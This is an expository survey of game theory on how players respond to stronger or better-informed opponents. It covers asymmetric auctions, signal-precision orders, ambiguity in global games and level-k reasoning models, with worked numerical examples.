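| Bid | Chance before | Profit before | Chance after | Profit after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
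| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The new belief dominates the old one, because no bid wins more often than before, but her best bid falls from 1 to 0. Bidding 1 instead of 0 cuts her profit from winning by a third, so it has to raise her chance of winning by at least half to be worthwhile. Under the old belief, bidding 1 doubled that chance, but under the new belief it raises the chance by only a third.

*Investment Incentives in Procurement Auctions* (Arozamena and Cantillon, 2000) gives a smooth example in which two firms compete for a contract. The lowest bid wins, so a firm competes harder by bidding lower. Costs are uniform between 0 and 1, and in equilibrium a firm with cost $c$ bids $(1+c)/2$. If one firm starts to bid $\sqrt c$ instead, which is lower at every cost below 1, the other's best response is to bid *higher*. With a cost of 0, it raises its bid from 0.50 to 0.58. Arozamena and Cantillon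 compare this firm to a monopolist who raises the price when demand falls. Both decisions depend on the percentage of wins or customers that a higher price would lose, and this percentage can fall even as the total number of wins or customers falls.

In an open ascending auction with private values, believing that an opponent is stronger does not change a bidder's strategy. She should stay in until the price reaches her own value, whatever she believes about the others.

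### Equilibrium between unequal bidders

A stronger opponent can thus raise or lower a bidder's best response in a first-price auction, but equilibrium behaviour is more regular. *Asymmetric Auctions* (Maskin and Riley, 2000) studies a "strong" and a "weak" bidder whose values are independent. The strong bidder's value distribution is higher in essentially the reverse hazard rate order, and both bidders know this. In one case the paper solves, the weak bidder's value is uniform between 0 and 1 and the strong bidder's is uniform between 0 and 2. The paper's formulas then give the following bids for a bidder whose value is 1.

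| Bidder | Against a weak rival | Against a strong rival |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Strong | 0.43 | 0.50 |

Maskin and Riley prove in general that weak and strong bidders both bid closer to their values against a strong rival than against a weak one. In an auction between a weak bidder and a strong one, the weak bidder bids more than the strong bidder would with the same value, so the object sometimes goes to the person who values it less.

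In this example, the weak bidder's response comes entirely from equilibrium feedback. Suppose he secretly learned that his rival was strong, while she went on bidding half her value, as she would against an equal. Her bids would be uniform between 0 and 1 instead of between 0 and 0.5, but the reverse hazard rate at any bid up to 0.5 would be $1/b$ in both cases, so he would still bid half his value. She would then have no reason to bid more than 0.5, so she lowers her high bids, which packs her bids more closely together. Each small increase in the weak bidder's bid now beats more of them, so he bids higher.

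The strong bidder holds back the most when the gap between the two bidders' values is very large. In another of Maskin and Riley's examples, the weak bidder's values lie between 0 and 1 and the strong bidder's between 2 and 3. The strong bidder always bids 1, just enough to be sure of winning. Against an equally strong rival, she would bid between 2 and 2.5.

These results also require more than dominance. Maskin and Riley mention the distributions $F_w(v)=3v-v^2$ and $F_s(v)=3v-2v^2$, for which the strong bidder's values dominate but the ratio $F_s/F_w$ falls as $v$ rises. For small values, a weak bidder then bids about $v/2-v^2/6$ against the strong rival and $v/2-v^2/18$ against another weak one, so he holds back against the stronger opponent.

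One can also ask how bidding changes when a known opponent improves. Lebrun (1998), in *Comparative Statics in First Price Auctions*, established the basic result, and Arozamena and Cantillon extended it to bidders with different ranges of costs, to risk aversion and to more than two bidders. With two firms, if one firm's cost distribution improves in the hazard rate sense, both firms' bid distributions shift towards lower bids. The other firm bids lower at every cost. The improved firm may not, because it can take a larger margin at a given cost, just as the strong bidder in the table bids less than a weak one would against the same rival. With more than two firms, all with the same attitude to risk, Arozamena and Cantillon prove that the others collectively bid more aggressively if the improving firm starts no better than any of them and ends up at least as good as all of them. The same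 seems to hold when the strongest or the weakest firm improves but keeps its position, though they could not prove it.

They conclude that first-price auctions behave like games with strategic complements in comparisons of equilibria, even though their best responses lack this property. The reaction to a stronger opponent can be large. In one example, one firm's costs are uniformly distributed between 0 and 10 and its rival's between 0 and 5. If the weaker firm could match the rival's technology for free, its expected profit would fall from 0.90 to 0.83 because the rival would bid much more aggressively, so the firm would rather keep the improvement secret.

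Hopkins and Kornienko find that when all bidders' value distributions rise together in the likelihood ratio order, every type bids more in a first-price auction. If the distribution changes from uniform to $F(v)=v^2$, bids rise from $v/2$ to $2v/3$. In the all-pay auction, the same change makes bidders with values below 0.75 bid less. The effects differ because a losing bidder pays nothing in a first-price auction.

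These results assume independent values. *Advances in Auctions* (Kaplan and Zamir, 2014) gives an example from Matthew Jackson and Jeroen Swinkels in which two bidders' values are spread evenly over all pairs that add up to at most 1. A bidder with value 1 knows that her rival's value is 0, so she has no reason to bid above 0. If bids rose with value, everyone else would have to bid 0 too, and then anyone with a positive value could win for certain by bidding slightly more. The example has no equilibrium in monotone pure strategies because the bidder who most wants the object also expects the weakest opposition.

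### Do bidders hold back in the laboratory?

Maskin and Riley predict that a bidder will "low-ball", or bid very little, when there is a good chance that her rival does not want the object. In their example, one bidder's value is uniform between 0 and 1, while the other's is 0 half the time and otherwise uniform over the same range. They calculate that the seller earns 0.150 on average in a first-price auction and 0.167 in an open auction. The first-price auction earns about 10% less because the stronger bidder holds back.

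Paul Pezanis-Christou tested this kind of prediction in a laboratory experiment published in 2002, in which one bidder in each pair was more likely to be unable to compete. First-price auctions were predicted to bring in less revenue, but they did not, because subjects with low values bid too aggressively. This is evidence against the predicted amount of low-balling, but weaker evidence about how people respond to an opponent's strength. Subjects in first-price experiments often bid above the risk-neutral prediction even when everyone's values come from the same distribution. Risk aversion or a wish to win could lead bidders to bid this high even if they judge their rivals correctly.

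Maskin and Riley also predict that strong bidders prefer open auctions and weak ones prefer first-price auctions, and behaviour outside the laboratory fits this. Strong bidders dislike first-price auctions because weak rivals bid so close to their values. Before the American spectrum auctions of the 1990s, buyers who thought themselves strong clearly preferred some open format. In timber auctions in the Pacific Northwest, local firms that owned neighbouring tracts lobbied successfully against sealed bids. These preferences suggest that experienced bidders expect weaker rivals to bid harder against them, although open auctions may have appealed to them for other reasons.

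### Provocation and retreat

In a political conflict, it is often unclear whether the players' actions are complements or substitutes. *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict*, by Sandeep Baliga and Tomas Sjöström (2012), presents a model that covers both cases. Two leaders each choose to be a hawk or a dove. Being a hawk lowers leader $i$'s payoff by $c_i$, an amount only that leader knows. A hawk who faces a dove gains $\mu$, and the dove loses $d$. Neither $\mu$ nor $d$ applies if both leaders make the same choice.

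A leader who thinks the other will be a hawk with probability $p$ avoids an expected loss of $pd$ by being a hawk and gains $(1-p)\mu$ on average. The leader therefore chooses hawk if

$$c_i\ \le\ \mu+p\,(d-\mu).$$

When $d$ is greater than $\mu$, leaders are hawkish mainly out of fear. A higher $p$ then makes the hawkish choice more attractive, and the game has strategic complements. When $\mu$ is greater than $d$, leaders are hawkish mainly to take advantage of a dove, and a higher $p$ makes the hawkish choice less attractive.

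To compare the two cases, suppose both leaders' costs are initially uniform between 0 and 1. An incident then inflames opinion in country B, and everyone learns that its leader's cost is now uniform between 0 and 0.8. The table gives each leader's probability of choosing hawk in equilibrium.

| | A before | A after | B before | B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complements ($\mu=0.2$, $d=0.6$) | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
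| Substitutes ($\mu=0.6$, $d=0.2$) | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.56 |

The same provocation makes A's leader more hawkish with complements and more dovish with substitutes. B's leader becomes more hawkish in both cases, partly because of the lower cost. The other reason is that B's leader now has more to fear from A with complements, while A is more likely to give way with substitutes.

In Baliga and Sjöström's analysis, the provocation is only a public message, sent by an extremist who knows how costly it is for the leader of one country to act hawkishly. When the leaders' actions are strategic complements, a hawkish extremist can make both leaders more hawkish and worse off. When the actions are strategic substitutes, a hawkish extremist has no influence, but a dovish one can make one leader more dovish and the other more hawkish.

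The reason is that the foreign leader must have grounds for believing the message. Any extremist would like the foreign leader to be a dove. If actions are substitutes, a hawkish extremist could make the home leader tougher only by making the foreign leader softer. That would benefit the extremist whatever the home leader's cost, so the message would reveal nothing about that cost. If actions are complements, the extremist can make the home leader more hawkish only by making the foreign leader more hawkish too. This benefits the extremist only for some values of the home leader's cost, so the message carries information and both leaders respond to it.

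## What follows when beliefs become sharper or vaguer instead of higher?

A player can learn more about an opponent, or become less sure what to believe about him, without coming to think him stronger or weaker on average. The orders used so far rank beliefs as higher or lower, so they do not apply directly to either change.

Suppose she considers types 1, 2 and 3 equally likely and replaces the earlier test with a sharper one. The three types pass the earlier test with probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and the sharper one with probabilities 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9.

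| Result | Belief after the old test | Mean type | Belief after the sharper test | Mean type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | (0.13, 0.33, 0.53) | 2.40 | (0.07, 0.33, 0.60) | 2.53 |
| Fail | (0.53, 0.33, 0.13) | 1.60 | (0.60, 0.33, 0.07) | 1.47 |

The sharper test gives her a higher belief after a pass and a lower one after a fail than the old test does. It cannot give her a higher belief after both, because under Bayes' rule her possible beliefs, weighted by the probability of each result, average to her prior. In the effort game, if the rival plays his type plus 2, she adds 2.2 or 1.8 to her own type with the old test, and 2.27 or 1.73 with the sharper one. Her effort therefore varies more with the sharper test, but its average stays the same.

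### Ranking signals by precision

Let $\theta$ be what the player wants to know, such as the opponent's type or the size of a market. The strictest way to rank signals about $\theta$ comes from David Blackwell's work in the early 1950s. It ranks one signal above another if adding random errors to the first reproduces the second. For example, misreporting one in eight results of the sharper test reproduces the old test, so the sharper test ranks higher. A decision maker does at least as well with the higher-ranked signal whatever her payoffs are, but few pairs of signals can be ranked this way.

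In 1988 Erich Lehmann proposed an order for signals with the MLRP that ranks more of them. Let $G(s\mid\theta)$ be the chance that the first signal is at most $s$, and $F(s\mid\theta)$ the same chance for the second. Take any value $s$ of the first signal and find the value $s'$ of the second that has the same percentile in state $\theta$:

$$F(s'\mid\theta)=G(s\mid\theta).$$

The second signal is more accurate if, for every $s$, $s'$ never falls as $\theta$ rises. In other words, turning the first signal into the second means moving it up more, or down less, when the state is higher. For example, suppose both signals equal $\theta$ plus normal noise, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.5. Then $s'=s/2+\theta/2$, which rises with $\theta$, so the less noisy signal is more accurate. Lehmann showed that a more accurate signal is at least as valuable for a class of payoffs with single crossing,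 whatever the prior. Quah and Strulovici extended this to payoffs with interval dominance.

The supermodular stochastic order asks for less. It compares how closely two signals move with the state, given a particular prior. Rescale the signals so that each value is equally likely under both, for instance by replacing a score with its percentile. The second signal is then higher if

$$\Pr\nolimits_2(\theta\le k,\ s\le m)\ \ge\ \Pr\nolimits_1(\theta\le k,\ s\le m)\quad\text{for all } k \text{ and } m,$$

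so that low signals go with low states more often. Equivalently, every function of the state and the signal that has increasing differences has at least as high an expectation under the second signal.

The two orders can disagree because only Lehmann's holds for every prior. Suppose types 1, 2 and 3 pass a third test with probability 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9. Under the even prior, this test is higher than the old one in the supermodular order. But the old test is more informative for a player who has ruled out type 3 and thinks types 1 and 2 equally likely. For that player, the chance of type 2 becomes 0.71 or 0.38 after the old test, depending on the result, and 0.67 or 0.43 after the third. Lehmann's order therefore cannot rank the third test above the old one. As with beliefs, an order that ranks more signals guarantees less about payoffs. Susan Athey and Jonathan Levin proved that a signal is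 more valuable to every decision maker whose payoff has increasing differences exactly when it is higher in the supermodular order.

*Ranking Statistical Experiments via the Linear Convex Order and the Lorenz Zonoid* (Chen, 2025) proposes another order, which compares how widely signals disperse posterior beliefs, and applies it to choices between two actions.

### How one player's signal spreads everyone's actions

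In a game, a better signal for one player also affects the others, because they know that her actions will follow the state more closely. Consider two players who choose effort, with payoffs

$$a_i\,[\theta+X(a_j)]-a_i^2/2.$$

The state $\theta$ is 0 or 3 with equal probability, and effort cannot exceed 7. The function $X$ is increasing, so efforts are complements. Player 1 always knows $\theta$. Player 2 at first knows nothing about it, and then gets a signal that reveals it. It is common knowledge that player 2 gets this signal. The table gives the equilibrium efforts for three choices of $X$. Where there are two numbers, the first is for $\theta=0$ and the second for $\theta=3$.

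| $X(a)$ | Player 1 before | Player 2 before | Both players after |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a^2/16$ | 0.21 or 3.21 (mean 1.71) | 1.82 | 0 or 4 (mean 2) |
| $a/2$ | 1.5 or 4.5 (mean 3) | 3 | 0 or 6 (mean 3) |
| $\sqrt{1+3a}/2$ | 1.60 or 4.60 (mean 3.10) | 3.06 | 1 or 5 (mean 3) |

In every row, player 1's effort also becomes more variable, even though her information hasn't changed. Before the change, player 2 worked equally hard in both states. Now he works hard in the good state and does little in the bad one, so she does more in the good state and less in the bad one.

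Average effort depends on the shape of $X$. In the first row, the gain from a rival's extra effort grows with the effort he already makes. Effort then rises more in the good state than it falls in the bad state, so average effort rises. In the last row, the gain shrinks as his effort grows, and average effort falls.

Mekonnen and Leal Vizcaíno (2022), in *Bayesian comparative statics*, prove this for games in which actions complement one another and the states, and beliefs rise with signals. Each player's signal must also be independent of the others' signals once the states are given. The conditions concern a player's marginal payoff, which is the gain from a little more of her own action:

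- If the marginal payoff is convex in each player's action, and the complementarities grow stronger as actions rise, a better signal for any player spreads out every player's equilibrium actions and raises their mean.
- If the marginal payoff is concave in each player's action, and the complementarities grow weaker, a better signal spreads the actions out and lowers their mean.

Here "better" means higher in the supermodular order, and both statements allow the mean to stay the same. More exactly, in the first case the average of a player's highest actions never falls, whether one takes the highest 10%, the highest half or all of them. In the second case the average of the lowest actions never rises. Games with quadratic payoffs meet both conditions, which is why the mean stays at 3 in the middle row. A joint project whose probability of success is the product of everyone's efforts meets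 the first condition.

When there are several equilibria, the greatest and least ones move in this way. The supermodular order is also necessary, because for any change in signals that does not satisfy it, Mekonnen and Leal Vizcaíno construct a quadratic game in which actions do not spread out as described.

Without conditions on the shape of payoffs, a better signal can make actions less variable. Suppose a player's best action rises steeply when she is unsure and levels off as she becomes more certain. In a version of one of Mekonnen and Leal Vizcaíno's examples, she chooses 1, 2, 5, 8 or 9 when she believes the chance of the high state is 1/6, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3 or 5/6. With the better signal, her belief ends up at 1/6, 1/2 or 5/6 with equal probability, so her actions are 1, 5 and 9, with a variance of 10.7. With the worse signal, her belief ends up at 1/3 or 2/3 with probability 1/3 each,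 or at 1/6 or 5/6 with probability 1/6 each, and the variance is 11.3. The variance is lower with the better signal because a third of the time she learns nothing and chooses the middle action, 5.

Whether the mean rises or falls matters to anyone who controls the information. In the first row of the table, an organiser who wants to maximise total effort should tell player 2 the state, while in the last row the organiser should withhold it. Mekonnen and Leal Vizcaíno derive general conditions of this kind for a sender who chooses how much to disclose to several players.

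### What a better signal is worth

In *Endogenous information acquisition in Bayesian games with strategic complementarities*, Amir and Lazzati (2016) study games of complements in which players buy signals about a common state without seeing what the others buy. A player's expected payoff rises or stays the same as her own signal improves, again in the supermodular order. She wants to choose a high action when the state is high and when her rivals' actions are high, and a better signal helps her predict both.

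The second benefit can be larger than the first. In the middle row of the table, if player 1 did not know $\theta$ either, both players would choose 3, and secretly learning $\theta$ would raise player 2's expected payoff from 4.5 to 5.6. If player 1 knows $\theta$ and chooses 1.5 or 4.5, learning $\theta$ raises player 2's expected payoff from 4.5 to 7.0, because he then also learns player 1's effort.

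If player 1 finds out that he has learned it, she responds as in the table, and his expected payoff rises to 9. Amir and Lazzati do not extend their result to cases where others can see a player acquire information, and they know of no general treatment of such cases. Their theorem therefore does not rule out that a player whose rivals can see he has a better signal ends up worse off because of how they react.

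A better signal also makes the player's strategy more extreme, holding the others' strategies fixed. She trusts the signal more, so she chooses a lower action than before after sufficiently low signals and a higher one after sufficiently high signals. For signals in between, her action may rise or fall. Under stronger conditions, Mekonnen and Leal Vizcaíno extend this result from the ends of the range to the whole distribution of actions.

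Amir and Lazzati also ask how much information players will buy. If each additional unit of spending improves the signal by more than the last, a player buys either the best signal available or the worst. Suppose player 2 in the example can spend an amount $x$ between 0 and 1 to learn $\theta$ with probability $x^2$. Since knowing $\theta$ is worth about 2.53 to him, his net gain is $2.53x^2-x$. This is 0 if he spends nothing, negative if he spends a little, and highest at 1.53 if he spends the maximum. Amir and Lazzati acknowledge that increasing returns are a restrictive assumption, and many signals probably have diminishing returns.

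### When a player holds a set of beliefs

In all these cases the player can put a probability on everything she doesn't know. She may instead find several beliefs about her opponent plausible and have no way to weigh them. Economists call this ambiguity. In a common model of it, from Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler (1989), the player evaluates each action by its lowest expected payoff across these beliefs and chooses the action for which that payoff is highest.

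To say when such a player chooses higher actions, one has to rank sets of beliefs. Dziewulski and Quah (2021), in *Comparative statics with linear objectives*, extend first-order stochastic dominance to convex sets. A set $\Lambda'$ is higher than a set $\Lambda$ if for every $\lambda$ in $\Lambda$ and every $\lambda'$ in $\Lambda'$ there are beliefs $\mu$ in $\Lambda$ and $\mu'$ in $\Lambda'$ such that

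$$\lambda' \text{ dominates } \mu,\qquad \mu' \text{ dominates } \lambda,\qquad \lambda+\lambda'=\mu+\mu'.$$

The simplest example is the set of all beliefs between a lowest and a highest one. The set rises if both of these beliefs rise. We can take $\mu$ to be the greatest lower bound of $\lambda$ and $\lambda'$, and $\mu'$ to be their least upper bound. Both bounds always exist when there is a single opponent.

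If payoffs have increasing differences, a higher set of beliefs cannot lower the player's best action. To see why, compare a low action with a high one. Let $L(t)$ and $H(t)$ be their payoffs against type $t$, and suppose $H-L$ never falls as $t$ rises. Let $\lambda$ be the worst belief in $\Lambda$ for the low action, and $\lambda'$ the worst belief in $\Lambda'$ for the high action. Then

$$\begin{aligned}E_{\lambda'}[H]+E_\lambda[L]&=E_{\lambda'}[H-L]+E_{\mu}[L]+E_{\mu'}[L]\\&\ge E_{\mu}[H-L]+E_{\mu}[L]+E_{\mu'}[L]=E_\mu[H]+E_{\mu'}[L].\end{aligned}$$

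The first line uses $\lambda+\lambda'=\mu+\mu'$, and the second uses the dominance of $\lambda'$ over $\mu$. The right-hand side is at least the high action's worst-case payoff under $\Lambda$ plus the low action's worst-case payoff under $\Lambda'$. Rearranging shows that the high action's worst-case payoff minus the low action's is at least as large under $\Lambda'$ as under $\Lambda$. Dziewulski and Quah also prove the converse, that if the sets are not ranked in this way, this gap shrinks for some payoff with increasing differences.

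A simpler condition would require every belief in the new set to dominate some belief in the old one. This raises the worst-case value of anything that increases with the opponent's type, but it does not ensure higher actions. Dziewulski and Quah (2024), in *Supplement to “Comparative Statics with Linear Objectives”*, give a counterexample with the following payoffs.

| | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 |
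|---|---|---|---|
| Low action | 5 | 5 | 21 |
| High action | 0 | 8 | 24 |

At first the player considers the beliefs $(1/2,\,1/4,\,1/4)$ and $(1/4,\,5/8,\,1/8)$ and all mixtures of them. The low action yields 9 under the first belief and 7 under the second, while the high action yields 8 under both. She takes the high action because its worst case is 8 and the low action's is 7. Then her set shrinks to the single belief $(1/2,\,0,\,1/2)$, which dominates the first of the old beliefs. The low action now yields 13 and the high action 12, so she takes the low one. The low action's old worst case was the second belief, which made type 3 unlikely. When she drops that belief, the low action's worst case improves by more than the high action's.

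### Unreliable news in global games

Ambiguity about a signal's precision can have very different effects from low precision. *Strategic Ambiguity in Global Games* (Ui, 2024) opens with an example in which many people decide whether to invest in a project. Investing pays 2 if the project succeeds and $-1$ if it fails, and staying out pays 0. The project succeeds if more than two thirds of the people invest and the state is good, which has probability 1/2. Without further information, there is an equilibrium in which everyone invests and another in which no one does.

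Now each person gets a private signal that matches the state with probability $p$, but all they know about $p$ is that it lies between 1/2 and 1. If they consider the worst case for investing, the only equilibrium is for no one to invest:

1. Someone with a bad signal fears that the signal is reliable. If $p=1$, the state is certainly bad, so she stays out.
2. Someone with a good signal fears that signals are unreliable. If $p=1/2$, half of the others have bad signals and stay out, as step 1 showed. Fewer than two thirds can then invest, so she stays out too.

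If everyone knew signals were worthless, both equilibria would remain. Ambiguity about the signals' accuracy eliminates one because people treat bad news as accurate and good news as noise.

In a general model of global games, Ui finds that ambiguity about how precise signals are favours the safe action, whose payoff is constant. Signals known to be imprecise favour the action that would be better for a player who had no signal and expected half of the others, on average, to invest. If that is not the safe action, ambiguity and low precision have opposite effects.

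For example, suppose investing pays $\theta$ minus the share of people who stay out, where $\theta$ is normal with mean 0.55 and variance 0.5. A person who has no signal and expects half of the others to invest gains 0.05 on average from investing. The table gives the equilibrium threshold above which people invest.

| Variance of the error in private signals | Invest if the signal is above |
|---|---|
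| 0.5 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 0.08 |
| Unknown, between 0.25 and 1 | 0.44 |

When people know that signals are noisier, they rely more on the prior, which favours investing, so the threshold for investing falls. When they do not know how noisy signals are, a person with a below-average signal of 0.4 worries that it is accurate, and the threshold rises. If staying out is the better action without a signal, ambiguity and noise both discourage investment in this model, but enough ambiguity leaves a single equilibrium, while enough noise creates several.

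The same reasoning gives different predictions for two kinds of financial crisis. In a currency crisis, speculators attack a currency and succeed if enough of them join in. Not attacking is safe, so ambiguous news makes a crisis less likely, while news of known low quality makes it more likely. In a debt crisis, creditors refuse to renew a loan, and the borrower's project fails if too many refuse. Refusing is safe because the creditor gets the collateral, so ambiguous news makes a debt crisis more likely. News of known low quality has no effect on a debt crisis in the standard model.

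Ui applies the first prediction to Thailand, whose central bank hid its loss of foreign reserves before the baht collapsed in July 1997. The model suggests that if the bank had revealed the loss, more speculators would have attacked and the baht would have fallen earlier. That is plausible, but it is weak evidence that ambiguity mattered, because speculators with ordinary beliefs would also have attacked sooner if they had known how low the reserves were.

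The results hold for extremely cautious players, and Ui expects weaker effects if players are less averse to ambiguity. With a single belief, it is enough that the payoff from investing minus the payoff from staying out rises with the state and with the number of investors. With a set of beliefs, Ui has to assume that the payoff from investing never falls and the payoff from staying out never rises as either increases. Without this assumption the results can fail, as in the counterexample above, where the payoff from the low action rises from 5 to 21. Ui suggests that Dziewulski and Quah's ranking of sets could remove this restriction, but leaves the extension to future work.

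### Bounds on behaviour without equilibrium

An outside observer may not know which belief a player holds, even if the player does. Van Sloun assumes that each player's belief comes from a given set and that the other players don't know which one it is. Equilibrium is then too strong an assumption, because it requires players to predict one another's strategies correctly. Van Sloun instead looks for the *point rationalizable* actions, which are those that survive repeated elimination. In each round, an action survives if it is a best response to some belief in the set combined with some surviving action for each of the opponents' types. "Point" means that a player expects one definite action from each type.

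The result rests on four assumptions:

1. A player's expected gain from a higher action never falls when her own type rises or when she expects higher actions from her opponents.
2. She always has exactly one best action.
3. If two actions are best responses to some beliefs, any action between them is a best response to some mixture of those beliefs.
4. The set of beliefs about types contains a highest and a lowest one, in the sense of dominance.

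The surviving actions then form an interval in every round, and both ends of the interval rise with the player's own type. The upper end comes from combining the highest belief about the opponents' types with the highest surviving action of each type, and the lower end comes from combining the lowest belief with the lowest surviving actions. New information therefore changes the predicted range only if it changes the highest or lowest belief in the set.

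Van Sloun's main example is the two-firm pricing market described earlier, where a type is a unit cost. Firm $i$'s profit is $(p_i-\theta_i)(a-p_i+p_j)$, so its best price is

$$p_i=\frac{a+\theta_i+E[p_j]}{2}.$$

Costs lie between 0 and $\phi$. The lowest belief is that the rival's cost is uniform on the lower half of this range, the highest is that it is uniform on the upper half, and the set of beliefs contains all mixtures of the two. Let $a=10$ and $\phi=8$, and suppose prices cannot exceed 20. The bounds on the price of a firm with cost $\theta_i$ narrow as follows.

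| Round | Lowest price | Highest price |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5+\theta_i/2$ | $15+\theta_i/2$ |
| 2 | $8+\theta_i/2$ | $14+\theta_i/2$ |
| 3 | $9.5+\theta_i/2$ | $13.5+\theta_i/2$ |
| Limit | $11+\theta_i/2$ | $13+\theta_i/2$ |

In round 2, a firm with the highest belief expects its rival's cost to average 6 and its rival's price to average at most $15+3=18$, so it charges at most $(10+\theta_i+18)/2=14+\theta_i/2$. In general, the limits are $a+\phi/8+\theta_i/2$ and $a+3\phi/8+\theta_i/2$. If it were common knowledge that both firms thought costs were uniform over the whole range, the only rationalizable price would be $12+\theta_i/2$, in the middle of the interval.

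A higher set of beliefs raises the bounds, but not necessarily the price that a firm charges. If the average cost under the highest belief rises from 6 to 7, the upper bound rises by 0.5. Yet a firm that was charging $13+\theta_i/2$ may now charge less if it also changes its mind about what its rival believes. A firm with a higher cost may even charge less than one with a lower cost, as when a firm with a cost of 0 charges 13 and one with a cost of 2 charges 12.

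## Do people play differently against opponents they think reason further ahead?

An opponent can also be strong because he thinks further ahead. The players in earlier sections could reason through any number of steps, and their types were costs, abilities or signals. In level-k models, a player's type is the number of steps she reasons.

The usual example is a guessing game. Each player chooses a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two thirds of the average wins a prize. In equilibrium everyone chooses 0, but first-time players rarely do. In 1995 Rosemarie Nagel explained their choices by how many steps of reasoning they take. Level-0 players choose at random, so they average 50. A level-1 player thinks everyone else is at level 0 and chooses two thirds of 50, or 33.3. A level-2 player thinks everyone else is at level 1 and chooses 22.2, and so on.

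In Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin-Kuan Chong's cognitive hierarchy model (2004), a player thinks that the others are spread over all the levels below hers, in their true relative proportions. The model usually assumes that levels follow a Poisson distribution. If the mean is 1.5, 22% of people are at level 0, 33% at level 1 and 25% at level 2. A level-2 player thinks that 40% of the others are at level 0 and 60% at level 1, so she expects an average of 40 and chooses two-thirds of that, 26.7. *A Bayesian hierarchical model for inferring player strategy types* (2014) explains that these beliefs are nested. Removing the top level from a player's belief and rescaling the rest gives the belief of a player one level below her.

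In both models, every player assumes that she reasons further ahead than anyone else. She therefore places a stronger opponent closer to her own level, but still below it.

### Seeing mostly one's near equals

The "Connected Minds" model of Ebrahimi and colleagues connects the two. People meet others who think much as they do, or a website shows them such people first, and they take this sample for the whole population. Let $f(h)$ be the true share of people at level $h$. A level-$k$ player's belief about the levels below her is

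$$g_k(h)=\frac{w_h}{w_0+w_1+\dots+w_{k-1}},\qquad\text{where } w_h=f(h)\,p^{\,k-h}.$$

Here $p$ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much of the population she can see. (In earlier sections, $p$ was a belief.) Each additional level of distance between her and another person multiplies his weight in her belief by $p$. At $p=1$ this is the cognitive hierarchy model. As $p$ approaches 0, all the weight goes to the level just below hers, as in Nagel's model.

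Lowering $p$ raises the belief in the likelihood ratio order. To prove it, take $p'<p$ and divide the new belief by the old one. The true shares cancel, which leaves

$$\frac{g_k'(h)}{g_k(h)}=C\left(\frac{p'}{p}\right)^{k-h}=C\left(\frac{p'}{p}\right)^{k}\left(\frac{p}{p'}\right)^{h},$$

where $C$ does not depend on $h$. Since $p/p'$ is greater than 1, the ratio rises with $h$.

In the population with a mean of 1.5 steps, a level-3 player's belief over levels 0, 1 and 2 is $(0.28,\,0.41,\,0.31)$ at $p=1$ and $(0.12,\,0.35,\,0.53)$ at $p=0.5$. The ratios of the second belief to the first are 0.43, 0.85 and 1.71, doubling at each level, and the mean level she expects rises from 1.03 to 1.41. Players at very high levels are more mistaken. Their belief approaches a Poisson distribution with mean $1.5/p$, so at $p=0.5$ they think that people reason three steps on average, twice the true number.

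A change in $p$ shifts a player's belief more when she is less sure of her opponents' levels. Ebrahimi and colleagues show that a small cut in $p$ raises the mean level she expects by the size of the cut times the variance of her belief, divided by $p$. For the level-3 player at $p=1$, the variance is 0.58, so lowering $p$ by 0.1 raises the mean by about 0.06. A level-1 player is certain that everyone else is at level 0, so changing $p$ does not affect her belief.

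### Do deeper reasoners choose higher actions?

The step from beliefs to actions is less secure. Ebrahimi and colleagues prove that lowering $p$ raises total effort in games of complements, assuming that higher levels choose higher actions. Their proof goes up the levels one at a time. A player with a lower $p$ thinks that more of her opponents are at high levels, and opponents at each of these levels do at least as much as before. Given this assumption, both changes raise the effort she expects.

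In the guessing game, higher levels choose lower numbers. The table shows how the choices change with $p$.

| | $p=1$ | $p=0.5$ | $p$ near 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| Level 2 | 26.7 | 25.0 | 22.2 |
| Level 3 | 23.9 | 20.6 | 14.8 |

A player's best guess rises with the guesses she expects from others, so in this respect guesses are strategic complements. But if she comes to think her opponents are smarter, she chooses a lower number.

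By Ebrahimi and colleagues' own formula, greater transparency, meaning a higher $p$, raises the average guess in this game, although they mistakenly argue that it pulls the average towards 0. With a mean of 1.5 steps, the average guess is 32.3 at $p=0.5$ and 33.5 at $p=1$. Their recommendation of transparency still holds in this example because guesses also become less spread out, and the average squared distance from the target falls from 231 to 216.

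In games with strategic complements, comparing levels 0 and 1 is enough to tell whether players who reason further ahead choose higher or lower actions. Suppose that level 1 chooses a higher action than level 0. A level-1 player considers only level-0 opponents, while a level-2 player also considers level-1 opponents. The level-2 player therefore expects higher actions from her opponents and chooses an action at least as high as level 1's. Because beliefs are nested in this way, the same argument applies to level 3 and each level above it. If level 1 instead chooses a lower action than level 0, each further level chooses the same action as the level before it or a lower one.

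The direction of the effect therefore depends on what people do when they do not think at all. In the effort game, if it is common knowledge that both players have ability 2, only their depth of reasoning is unknown. Each player's best response is then 2 plus half the effort they expect from their rival, and the equilibrium effort is 4. The table compares a population whose level-0 members make no effort with one whose level-0 members choose an effort of 8.

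| | Level 0 chooses 0 | Level 0 chooses 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Level 2, $p=1$ | 2.60 | 5.40 |
| Level 2, $p=0.5$ | 2.75 | 5.25 |
| Level 3, $p=1$ | 2.82 | 5.18 |
| Level 3, $p=0.5$ | 3.08 | 4.92 |

In both columns, deeper reasoning brings a player closer to the equilibrium. A player who expects smarter rivals works harder if level-0 players start below the equilibrium and less hard if they start above it. The payoffs and the complementarity are the same in both cases.

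Believing that their neighbours reason further ahead can also make people either more or less willing to adopt a technology, one of Ebrahimi and colleagues' own examples. In Vives's adoption game with independent costs, $\beta=1$ and $\sigma=1$, suppose that level-0 people adopt at random half of the time. Level-1 people then adopt if their cost is at most 0.5. If the mean cost is 0.4, 54% of them adopt, which is more than at level 0, so the belief makes people more willing to adopt. If the mean cost is 0.6, only 46% of them adopt, and the belief makes people less willing.

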